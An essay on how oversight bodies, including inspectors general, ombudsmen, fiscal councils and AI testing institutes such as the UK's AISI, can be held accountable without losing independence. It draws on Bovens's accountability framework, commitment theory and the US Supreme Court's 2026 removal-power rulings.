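# Holding AI oversight bodies to account without weakening their independence

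## Oversight bodies, and what it means for them to be independent and answerable

An oversight body, or overseer, is an organisation or official whose job is to check another organisation and report the findings. Auditors check how ministries spend money, ombudsmen look into complaints against public offices, and since 2023 some governments have run institutes that test advanced AI systems. Overseers make mistakes and come under pressure, so somebody has to check them too. The difficulty is doing so without letting whoever checks them dictate their findings.

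A small dispute in the UK Parliament is a typical case. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked to meet the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date in the party-conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to the minister for AI. De Zoete appeared on 13 October on a panel with two senior civil servants, according to the witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), published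 by the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to keep returning to unanswered questions.

Most people would accept that MPs may press a public body to reply to letters, but would have objected if the committee had told AISI which models to test or asked it to soften a result. The hard cases fall between these two kinds of intervention.

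### Five kinds of overseer

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Federal law establishes 70 such posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An inspector general can read the agency's records, subpoena documents, interview people under oath and hire staff without the agency's permission. The agency head cannot block an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds. Compelling testimony has been harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-799* concerns a bill to let inspectors general subpoena testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, which implies that they generally lacked this power at the time. To prevent abuse, the bill called for three other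 inspectors general to review each such subpoena first. Inspectors general also cannot force an agency to adopt their recommendations.

An ombudsman, usually an official with ties to parliament, investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. More than 140 states have one at some level of government. National laws differ, but the *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), from the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers, the Venice Commission, offer a common standard to aim at. Under these principles, an ombudsman has an enforceable right to documents, even confidential ones, and can demand written explanations from officials. The ombudsman can also set a deadline for officials to respond to a recommendation, and they must reply but don't have to comply.

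A fiscal council is a public body that independently assesses a government's budget forecasts, and in some countries produces them. The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* sets out 22 principles for such bodies, covering matters such as resources, access to information and external evaluation. A council's founding law determines what it can compel. When Northern Ireland was considering a bill to establish its council in law, the OECD (2025) judged the text well aligned with ten of the principles and poorly aligned with seven. Access to government information was among the strengths. A council with that right can get figures from a finance ministry and publish its own assessment, but it cannot make the ministry change the budget.

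An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, such as AISI in Britain or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. In April 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's role as building evidence about risks to inform government decisions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI is not a regulator and has no power to compel companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that any action will follow when its assessment differs from the company's.

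A company safety board is a committee, trust or board that a company sets up to check its own safety or policy decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Meta's Oversight Board are examples. Its powers come from the company's charter, contracts or directors, so one board may be able to veto certain decisions while another can only advise. It has no authority over anyone outside the company, and the people who granted its powers can often take them back.

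Except for company boards with a veto, these overseers work almost entirely by gathering and reporting information. They can sometimes force an organisation to hand over documents or reply, but can hardly ever force it to change what it does. Their influence depends on whether other people believe their reports, which is the main reason their independence matters.

### Accountability and independence

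Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who thought the word had become a loose term of praise for good government and wanted a version that researchers could check against facts. Bovens breaks it into seven parts. An actor (1) has a relationship with a "forum", or account-holder, such as a parliament, a minister, a court or a company's owners, and (2) is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct. The account-holder can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

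Scholars disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some thought reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens argued that an actor who cannot face a sanction is only passing on information. The sanction can be informal, such as a humiliating televised hearing, and it can come from a third party, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Under this definition, an AI institute that put every report online would be transparent, but it would not be accountable unless a particular body could question it and act on the answers.

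Byrne's letter contains most of these parts. A committee demanded engagement, judged the delay unacceptable, and used a mild sanction, a written rebuke copied to the minister. The obligation to answer is less clear. In the British system, as Bovens describes it, officials answer to their minister and the minister answers to Parliament, so a committee that summons the head of an institute bypasses the minister who formally answers for it. An overseer may also have several account-holders at once, each wanting different information and applying its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. More accountability is not always better, and Bovens, Schillemans and ’t Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, observed that the literature contained complaints of both too little and too much accountability, with no good way to tell which was which.

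Independence has two meanings that are easily confused. Formal independence is protection written into law or charter through rules on appointment, term, removal, budget, access to information and the right to publish. Actual independence is how far an overseer's findings are free of outside pressure in practice. That pressure can come from people outside the organisation under scrutiny. The OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a study of national audit offices, lists legislators as well as governments among those who might exert undue influence, even though auditors commonly report to legislators.

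Formal protections of independence can fail in practice. US law requires the President's annual budget to show Congress how much each executive-branch inspector general originally requested and how much the President proposes, along with comments from any inspector general who thinks the difference would substantially hamper their work. This rule is meant to make punitive cuts visible, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a congressional investigation questioned whether the President was following it consistently. Conversely, an official whom a minister could dismiss at any time may still repeatedly issue adverse findings, which are published conclusions that are unwelcome to the overseen organisation or to the account-holder.

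Actual independence is much harder to observe than formal independence, which one can assess by reading a statute and listing its protections. An overseer that rarely publishes an adverse finding may be controlled by others, or may be checking an organisation that behaves well, and readers cannot tell which from its reports alone.

### How overseers go wrong

Capture is an overseer's steady drift towards serving those it oversees, or some other interested party, instead of the public. There are several theories of how it happens, but one reason for concern about AI institutes is clear. An institute that sees new models only because companies choose to allow it has a motive to be lenient with those companies, whether or not it acts on that motive.

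An overseer can also come to serve whoever appoints it. Of the 70 statutory inspectors general, 35 are appointed by the head of the body they audit, and in most of those cases that head, or the board that runs the body, can also remove them. This control over their jobs can influence them even if nobody threatens to use it.

An overseer that is honest and under no pressure can still do bad work. Its tests may measure the wrong thing or finish after the decision has been made. If nobody else can see the data or repeat the tests, its errors go uncorrected.

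A remedy for one of these failures can worsen another. The Venice Commission's principles recommend that an ombudsman serve a single term of at least seven years. They allow removal only for incapacity or misconduct, which parliaments and courts should read narrowly, and only by a vote at least as large as the one needed for election. These rules strongly protect an ombudsman who angers the government, but they also protect one who produces mediocre reports for seven years, because mediocrity is neither incapacity nor misconduct. Making dismissal easier would allow the mediocre ombudsman to be removed, but it would also make it easier for a government to remove one who challenges it.

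Hiring experts creates a similar dilemma. An AI institute that wants competent tests will want people who have built such systems, and many of those people come from the companies under test, may hold shares in them, and may hope to go back. A ban on hiring them would reduce one route to capture but probably make the tests worse. More supervision by ministers could correct a bias towards the companies but create one towards ministers. Some arrangements are still better than others, but a proposal to fix one of these failures (bias towards companies, bias towards ministers, or poor tests) needs checking against the other two.

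### Conduct and findings

An account-holder can review an overseer's conduct quite thoroughly without controlling its findings. Reviewing conduct means checking what the overseer spends, whether its methods are sound, whether its staff have conflicts of interest and whether it does things on time. Controlling findings means deciding what it studies, concludes and publishes. Byrne's complaint was about timeliness, so it concerned conduct.

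Rules for older oversight bodies already apply this idea. Under the Venice Commission's principles, an ombudsman takes no instructions from any authority, and an auditor may examine whether the ombudsman's spending was legal but not whether the ombudsman chose the right priorities. The Northern Ireland bill would let the fiscal council set its own work programme but would subject it to periodic external evaluation. The limit on auditors has a drawback, because an ombudsman could legally spend a whole year on trivial complaints and the auditor would still have to approve the accounts.

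Bovens draws a similar distinction between accountability and control. Accountability works after the fact, through explanation and judgement. Control is wider, and includes orders, directives and financial incentives that steer conduct in advance. The match is not exact, since an account-holder may reasonably ask an overseer to defend a published conclusion. Asking why AISI rated a model as dangerous does not change the rating. Criticism of methods comes closest to the line between accountability and control. A reviewer who objects that a test had too few trials is criticising conduct, but one who insists that the right method would have shown the model to be safe is close to dictating the result.

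Publication needs particular care because control over it is hard to see from outside. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs two passages from a letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had sent the day before, and promised to release the full letter that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) then appeared on the government's website under the name of the Prime Minister's Office. Nobody concealed anything, and the recipient of a private letter normally decides whether to publish it. But an institute that could reach the public only in this way would depend on the recipient liking what it wrote.

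The distinction between conduct and findings has a deeper weakness because, as Bovens points out, people who expect an unwelcome judgement adjust their behaviour beforehand. A minister who reviews only conduct, but who can cut the budget or end the director's contract because of that review, may influence findings without ever mentioning them. What an account-holder can do after the review therefore matters, as well as what it may ask during it.

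Conflicts of interest show how hard it can be to police an overseer's conduct without influencing its findings. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Clifford had accepted what Onwurah described as a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government could imagine a conflict too serious for recusal (standing aside from particular decisions) to solve. ARIA is not an overseer, but the same question could arise about the director of an AI institute. Removing a badly conflicted director is an ordinary remedy, but it also lets a minister choose who will write the next set of findings,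 and a minister unhappy with the last set could use the conflict as a respectable reason for the removal. It would help if someone other than the minister established the facts. Congress did something like this for inspectors general, whose own council has an Integrity Committee to investigate alleged wrongdoing among them, although the President or the agency head keeps the power to dismiss.

People who agree that overseers should be both independent and answerable disagree about how to achieve both. Some put protection first, and want overseers to have secure terms and budgets so that nobody can punish them for an adverse finding. Others argue that bodies that spend public money and influence public decisions should answer to elected officials, who can correct or replace them when they fail. A third group relies on publication, professional peers and competing bodies, which can expose bad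 work without giving any single person or institution power over the overseer.

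## The case for protecting overseers from dismissal and budget cuts

People who put protection first argue that an overseer who could be dismissed over a report may drop a line of inquiry, soften a conclusion or delay the report until after an election. The public sees none of this, because there is no document to leak if a finding was never made. On this view, dismissals matter mostly for their effect on the overseers who keep their posts.

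Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 11* argued that US law offered little comfort to an inspector general "worried about losing her job for doing it too well", and that Congress should let presidents remove one only for cause. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, call inspectors general truth tellers whose success depends on their independence. They cite the inspector general at the US Agency for International Development, whom the President dismissed soon after he reported on the damage from funding freezes and mass firings there. Lang is New York State's inspector general, so she is also defending her own profession.

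Silence leaves no record, so better evidence that fear changes decisions comes from a job where every decision is recorded. Trial judges in 39 American states stand periodically for re-election. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined sentences in 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges gave harsher sentences as their elections approached. They argue that voters know little about what judges do, so one publicised case can determine a judge's reputation. These judges answered to voters rather than to a minister, and someone who wants courts to follow public opinion might welcome the result. But it shows that professionals can shift their judgements to keep their posts without anyone telling them to.

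Whether that shift does harm depends on what the account-holder can find out. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, models an official who knows which of two actions is right and a public that can only guess. The official wants both to achieve something and to stay in office. If the wish to stay in office is strong and the public will not learn the truth before deciding whether to keep the official, every official picks the popular action. The threat of removal then wastes the official's knowledge and does not help the public remove bad officials, since good and bad ones behave alike. If the public is likely enough to learn the truth in time, the same threat makes officials choose correctly. The paper also argues that removable officials have less reason to make the effort to find the right answer, and concludes that officials who cannot be voted out should make highly technical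 decisions.

Overseers often don't meet this condition. A budget forecast can be checked against results within a year or two, but if a ministry quietly repairs a weakness that an auditor warned about, nobody learns how serious it was. The model also assumes that the public wants the right answer, but a minister facing an embarrassing report may not.

### The commitment argument

Overseers want protection because they fear dismissal and budget cuts, but a government needs its own reason to grant it. The usual reason comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always takes the best action available at the time can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule, even if it is well informed and wants only what society wants.

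One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to build dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Announcing that there will be no dams doesn't stop them, because they know the government will later want to break its promise.

The mathematics takes two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies now and later, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions now and later, and S the welfare of society. The first decision, x₁, depends on what people expect π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, and the government chooses π₂ so that

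∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made at the outset has one more term on the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

People's expectations about a later policy affect what they do earlier. A government that chooses its policy afresh in the second period has no reason to take this effect into account.

The same reasoning applies to inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls only if prices rise faster than people expected. People learn to expect policymakers to try this, so unemployment stays where it was and inflation ends up higher. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that take a long time to change, perhaps with a two-year delay before changes take effect. Other economists saw an independent central bank as another way to make a promise of low inflation believable.

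An overseer decides whether to report a fault before the government decides whether to keep or dismiss her. Once the report is out, the government may want to dismiss her. She expects this and reports less, and readers who also expect it put less trust in what she does publish. A government that has given up the power to dismiss her benefits because people have more reason to believe her when she reports that all is well.

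Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that independent regulators exist mainly because elected governments are temporary and cannot bind their successors, which makes their long-term promises weak. A company that has built a water network cannot take the pipes elsewhere, so politicians will be tempted to force its prices below cost. Investors who expect this stay away unless somebody other than the politicians sets the rules. Majone cites the nearly thirty American states that created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. Some historians explain these commissions as an attempt to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

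Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested whether the need for credibility explains how much independence governments give regulators, scoring 33 regulators in seven European countries for formal independence. Economic regulators tended to score higher. The Italian and Belgian electricity regulators scored 0.75, while the French food safety agency scored 0.37. Gilardi concluded that the need for credibility explained a good deal of the variation. This is evidence about why governments grant independence, but it does not show that independent bodies do better work.

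The argument also applies imperfectly to overseers. A government that needs investment has a strong reason to limit its own power, but one with a great deal to hide gains little from a credible auditor. It may still agree to protect the auditor if it expects to lose office soon and wants its successor watched. Gilardi's *The Same, But Different* (2007) found partial support for this motive. In Western Europe, a higher risk of the government being replaced by a rival coalition was associated with more formal independence for regulators but less for central banks.

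A promise of independence also does little if the government can easily withdraw it. The central-bank research that Gilardi reviews found that independence lowered inflation only in countries with fairly strong checks and balances. Germany's central bank was more sensitive to political pressure when the politicians who could jointly revoke its independence were closer to agreement. If one party can repeal an overseer's founding law by an ordinary vote, the law protects her only while that party chooses to keep it.

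### What each protection blocks

The Venice Commission's 25 principles on ombudsmen, which it adopted in 2019 and the UN General Assembly has since acknowledged, serve as a standard for those offices. Fiscal councils have the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014). Both documents record what governments and practitioners agreed was good practice, rather than research findings. The ombudsman principles still responded to a real problem, as a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2019) was concerned that ombudsmen in many member states had faced threats.

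Appointment by more than one party stops a government from choosing an ally. Gilardi points out that credibility requires delegating to someone whose goals differ from one's own, whereas people normally delegate to someone with similar goals. The Venice Commission prefers election by a qualified majority of parliament (more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of the votes) after a public call for candidates. The OECD wants selection on merit, without regard to party, and suggests a role for parliament's budget committee. When a qualified majority is required, however, the parties may settle on someone bland or fail to agree at all.

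A long single term means an overseer can't be influenced by the hope of reappointment, a less obvious form of control than the threat of dismissal. The ombudsman's term should be longer than that of the appointing body, and the OECD likewise suggests terms longer than the electoral cycle. Neither list restricts the jobs overseers may take afterwards, so they may still want to please a future employer.

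For-cause removal rules stop a government from dismissing an overseer as punishment for a finding. The law has to state the grounds for dismissal, and the Venice Commission also wants the procedure to be public, which makes it harder to invent a fault. Eichenthal and colleagues would require notice to the legislature and have a deputy whom the legislature has already confirmed take over if a vacancy is not filled promptly. This would weaken the incentive to dismiss someone, because the government could not leave the office empty. Some systems add a veto, as in Britain, where a minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the head of the budget watchdog. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential removal power affects how far Congress can restrict dismissals.

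A guaranteed budget protects an overseer from being punished through funding cuts instead of dismissal. Under the Venice principles, the ombudsman proposes a draft budget, and nobody may cut the adopted budget during the year unless other state institutions take the same cut. The budget can still shrink the following year. The OECD suggests funding commitments over several years, and Eichenthal and colleagues would ban punitive cuts outright. Applying any of these rules requires some idea of how much money is enough, and the OECD's 2022 review of its own principles concluded that the evidence on this was still thin.

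A legal right to information protects an overseer from the organisation it oversees, which can otherwise block oversight by withholding information. The OECD wants the law to guarantee fiscal councils full and timely access to information, including the assumptions behind a budget, and to spell out any exceptions. The Venice principles extend the right to cover access to buildings and to people in detention. Without such a right, AI institutes depend on developers' cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute, AISI, the pre-release access to new models it had requested, although they had voluntarily promised it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a legal power to compel access to models and training data, a power AISI still lacks.

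A right to publish prevents a government from burying a report or releasing it on a busy news day. Fiscal councils should publish in their own name, with their data and methods, and fix the dates of major reports in advance. The Venice principles also call for immunity from legal action for what ombudsmen and their senior staff say or write officially, even after they leave office. Published reports also need an audience, and the OECD faulted the Northern Ireland bill for having no provisions on how the council would engage with the media or the public.

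These protections depend on one another. Even a director whom nobody can dismiss has little to report without data, and may withhold good data if the minister decides next year's budget. A government that wants to avoid criticism will use whichever form of pressure the law still allows.

### A worked example

Protection from dismissal makes poor overseers harder to remove, but it also makes sound ones less afraid to make adverse findings. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 overseers are sound and 20 are poor. If account-holders can dismiss overseers at will, they remove 16 of the poor ones, but 24 of the sound ones stay in their posts and avoid adverse findings out of fear. If account-holders can dismiss overseers only for cause, they remove only 6 poor ones, but only 8 sound ones avoid adverse findings.

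| | Dismissal at will | For-cause removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and active | 56 | 72 |
| Sound but silent | 24 | 8 |
| Poor and still in post | 4 | 14 |

Let g be the good that one active sound overseer does, and h the harm that one remaining poor overseer does. Dismissal at will is worth 56g − 4h, and for-cause removal is worth 72g − 14h. Protection adds 16 active sound overseers and 10 poor ones, which changes the total by 16g − 10h, so it is better if h is less than 1.6 times g.

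The sum gives a silent overseer a value of zero. If her bland reports do harm s by falsely reassuring people, the threshold rises to 1.6 times (g + s). The sum also treats vacancies as unfilled. If successors fill them, 80 per cent of the successors are sound, and fear silences them at the same rates as before (30 per cent under dismissal at will, 10 per cent under for-cause removal), the threshold falls to about 1.4, because a poor overseer's replacement is usually better. If only half the successors are sound, it rises to about 2.6. The choice of successors worried Mark Greenblatt, whom President Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general in January 2025. In PBS News' *Trump's firing of independent watchdogs raises concerns about government fraud and ethics*, he said the biggest fear was the politicisation of inspectors general.

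The result depends most on how many overseers stay silent out of fear. If dismissal at will silenced 12 sound overseers instead of 24, protection would add only 4 active ones, and the threshold would drop from 1.6 to 0.4. Nobody can count the silent overseers, so people who disagree about protection can each pick a number that suits them. The average also doesn't show which findings go missing. Overseers probably hold back most on the findings that would hurt the account-holder most, so counting silent overseers understates the harm.

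### Protection for the lazy and the biased

The main objection is that these rules protect lazy and biased overseers as well as good ones. Maskin and Tirole cite research that gives this objection some weight, showing that households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their regulators. Elected regulators may be pleasing voters with low prices that reduce future investment, but regulators insulated from voters may also have been too generous to the companies.

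Defenders of protection reply that for-cause removal still allows dismissal for neglect, and that others can expose bad work without the power to dismiss. The OECD's principles call for outside experts to evaluate a fiscal council's work, perhaps through a yearly review of its quality or a review by another country's council. They also recommend that the council's leaders answer questions in parliament. Majone argues more broadly that an unaccountable agency should be made more accountable without losing its independence. American regulators must give reasons, hold hearings and defend their decisions in court. This approach suits overseers less well, because a body that only publishes reports makes few decisions that a court could review.

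The reply works best against errors that appear in print, because critics can criticise a sloppy report but not a suppressed one. But bias, like fear, can go unseen. An overseer who never investigates her allies produces no bad report to criticise, and an outside reviewer will notice only by looking at the cases she turned down. The Venice principles make such bias harder to detect because they stop the financial auditor from questioning her priorities. A defender of protection could accept a review of those choices by other ombudsmen, provided the reviewers could publish their criticism but had no say over her job or budget.

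## The case for overseers who answer to elected officials

Critics of strong protection doubt that a review with no consequences is enough, because overseers make decisions that arguably belong to voters. Suppose an AI institute finds that a new model gives an amateur a slightly better chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Tests can estimate the increase, but they cannot settle whether it is acceptable given the model's benefits to medicine. Anyone who calls the model "safe" or "dangerous" is also making that judgment. Voters did not choose the institute's staff, and a testing expert has no special authority on how much risk a country should bear.

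In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the most important recent Supreme Court ruling on the subject, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that policymaking almost always involves trading one value against another, even when technical experts do it. His example was William Humphrey, a former congressman who in 1925 joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices. Humphrey apparently owed the job mainly to party loyalty, and he had close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. A rule against dismissing officials like Humphrey protects politicians from control by elected officials.

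The argument also concerns blame. Dismissal is the most serious consequence an account-holder can impose on an official. If a minister or president cannot dismiss an official, voters who dislike that official's decisions have nobody to vote out. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter*, argued that when officials use power badly, people need to know whom to blame and whom to fire. He also denied that insulated bodies escape politics, citing a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, wrote that shielding administrators from the President tends to increase Congress's power over them.

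### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 law that created it allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these faults and told them their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A district court ordered her reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the President, six to three.

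The majority began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. One person cannot do all that work, so officers do it on the President's behalf. Because they use the President's power, the President must answer for how they use it, and cannot do so without controlling them. In the majority's view, control requires the power to remove officers at will, meaning for any reason or none.

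Roberts relied on a 1789 debate, after which the First Congress passed a law that assumed the President could remove a department head. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a President could dismiss a postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The majority held that all three are uses of executive power, so the President must be able to remove the commissioners at will.

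That conclusion contradicted *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the FTC mostly helped Congress and the courts and used no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal. Congress then created dozens of agencies on this model. The 2026 majority called the old description of the FTC "almost fictional" and overruled the case. It kept only the idea that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule.

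### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep Lisa Cook in her post as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Cook over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before joining the Fed. The majority held that Trump owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and that a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. Trump may try again with the proper steps, and courts could then decide whether the allegation amounts to cause.

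Roberts, who wrote both opinions, used history to justify the exception for the Fed. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 under directors who answered only to private shareholders. Its successor, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, and the President could appoint and remove only five of them. The majority concluded that the founding generation wanted to protect monetary policy from political interference, and that the Fed continues that tradition.

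This is close to the commitment argument for protection. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the first bank, feared that even the suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. Roberts also accepted that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, the threat would affect what a governor said and how the governor voted. That reasoning is not specific to central banks. FTC commissioners presumably feel the same pressure, and so would the head of an AI agency. The majority in *Slaughter* did not need to deny this, because it read the Constitution as entitling the President to exert that pressure unless early history supports an exemption.

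Congress probably cannot use the Fed's exemption to protect other bodies. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to suggest that the Fed could take on new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, so trying to protect an AI regulator by putting it inside the Fed would be risky.

### The dissent and the open questions

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the majority's history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and the English Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss officials. On Sotomayor's reading, the 1789 debate was about whether the President needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer, and it left open whether Congress could limit the reasons for removal. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot restrict a power that the Constitution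 gives to the President.

Sotomayor seems to have the stronger argument about 1789. The dissent could quote Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar whose work the majority also cites, for the view that the First Congress did not deny itself authority to modify the removal power. The majority's argument is stronger on later practice, because Congress rarely restricted removal before 1887, and the President could dismiss most members of the early boards that Sotomayor offered as precedents.

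The dissenters also found the Federal Reserve exception hard to reconcile with the rule. If protecting commissioners stops the President from doing the job, it is unclear why protecting Fed governors does not, especially since the Fed can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The majority gave no test for how closely a modern body must resemble an early bank to qualify for the exception.

Sotomayor also denied that protected commissioners answer to nobody. The President names the FTC's chair, can influence its budget and could always dismiss a commissioner for neglect. The commission's priorities had also shifted from one administration to the next. This is a good reply to the claim that officials who cannot be removed at will are unaccountable. Even Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that elections cannot be the only check, since the President now controls agencies that also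 make rules and judge disputes.

The most important open question is whether Congress can still restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the President appoints. The Court allowed Congress to do so for some of them in 1886 and again in 1988. The 1988 case, *Morrison v. Olson*, concerned a counsel who investigated senior members of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the ruling may have cast doubt on these precedents. The majority described a chain of dependence that reaches down to "the lowest officers", and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the logic extends to inferior officers. The head of an AI institute inside a government department would probably be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee, so this question may matter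 more for AI testing than the fate of the FTC.

The justices also left open how their ruling applies to civil servants and to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that they did not decide whether an agency's past rules and penalties survive if its leaders were unconstitutionally protected from removal.

### An American AI regulator

If Congress created an AI regulator that could issue binding rules, fine developers or sue them, the President could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Giving the regulator several commissioners from both parties would not protect them from dismissal, because the FTC had the same structure.

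A body that only tested models and gave advice would have a better claim to protection. The Supreme Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It also cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Five justices joined that second passage, but Justice Clarence Thomas did not. A testing body that reported to Congress and had no power over companies would come closest to these descriptions. But Sotomayor's list of agencies the ruling may affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

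If an institute could compel access to models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, and punish companies that refused, it would start to look like an agency carrying out a mandate against private parties. These powers would make the institute less dependent on companies, but its director might lose her protection from removal by the President.

A dispute over the US Copyright Office may show where the boundary lies. Shira Perlmutter runs the office and, Newsday reported, advises Congress on copyright. According to SCOTUSblog, she received an email dismissing her in May 2025, one day after the office released a report on AI whose recommendations Trump allegedly disagreed with. An appeals court told the administration to let her keep working while she challenged the dismissal. The government argues that she uses executive power despite her ties to Congress. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s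 Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that the justices left her in her post after deciding *Slaughter* and *Cook*, but stressed that this was "not a ruling on the merits". Her office also registers copyrights, so a ruling against her would not settle the law for a body that only advises.

### Restraints that Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways in which Congress could still limit a President's influence over an agency:

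- The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, which makes it harder to replace a dismissed official with an ally. Congress could extend this requirement to inferior officers.
- A quorum rule can bar an agency from acting when it has too few members. The National Transportation Safety Board already has one.
- A supermajority rule can require more than a bare majority for a decision. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require support from the minority.
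- Procedural duties can fix the steps an agency must take, as existing laws do for making rules and collecting information.

Congress could also abolish an agency or take back its powers. Gorsuch expects that a President would veto a bill taking back powers, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

The Congressional Research Service notes that procedural restraints could leave an agency slow or unable to act. For an overseer, that could defeat the purpose. Confirmation, quorum and supermajority requirements can stop a President from using an agency, but a President who fears an adverse finding wants the agency to do nothing. That President could dismiss enough members to break the quorum, and the quorum rule would then block the report. Procedural duties look more useful. For example, Congress could require an AI testing body to publish every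 result by a fixed date, whoever runs it. A director who deferred to the President could still choose easy tests, but could not lawfully withhold a bad result.

### Ministers decide, experts advise

In the parliamentary version of the democratic argument, experts estimate a risk, and a minister decides whether to accept it and defends the decision to a parliament that can bring the government down. AISI's advisory role in Britain fits this pattern. The arrangement deals well with the complaint about unelected experts, because the public can eventually remove the person who decides how much risk it should bear. Advisers also have a fair claim to speak freely, since nobody has to follow their advice.

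Accountability through ministers works only if MPs can see the advice ministers receive. A minister who is warned in private can reject the warning without explaining why, and a government with a secure majority may not have to explain much in any case. Ministers also need the power to act on the advice. A Commons committee warned in 2026 that no action need follow when the AI Security Institute disagrees with a company, which suggests that ministers may have little such power.

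Estimating and deciding also overlap. The institute's staff choose which dangers to test for, how many attempts to allow and what result to call serious, and each choice involves a view about which risks matter. Publishing the raw figures alongside the verdict would reduce the problem, because a minister or an MP could then accept the measurements but reject the verdict.

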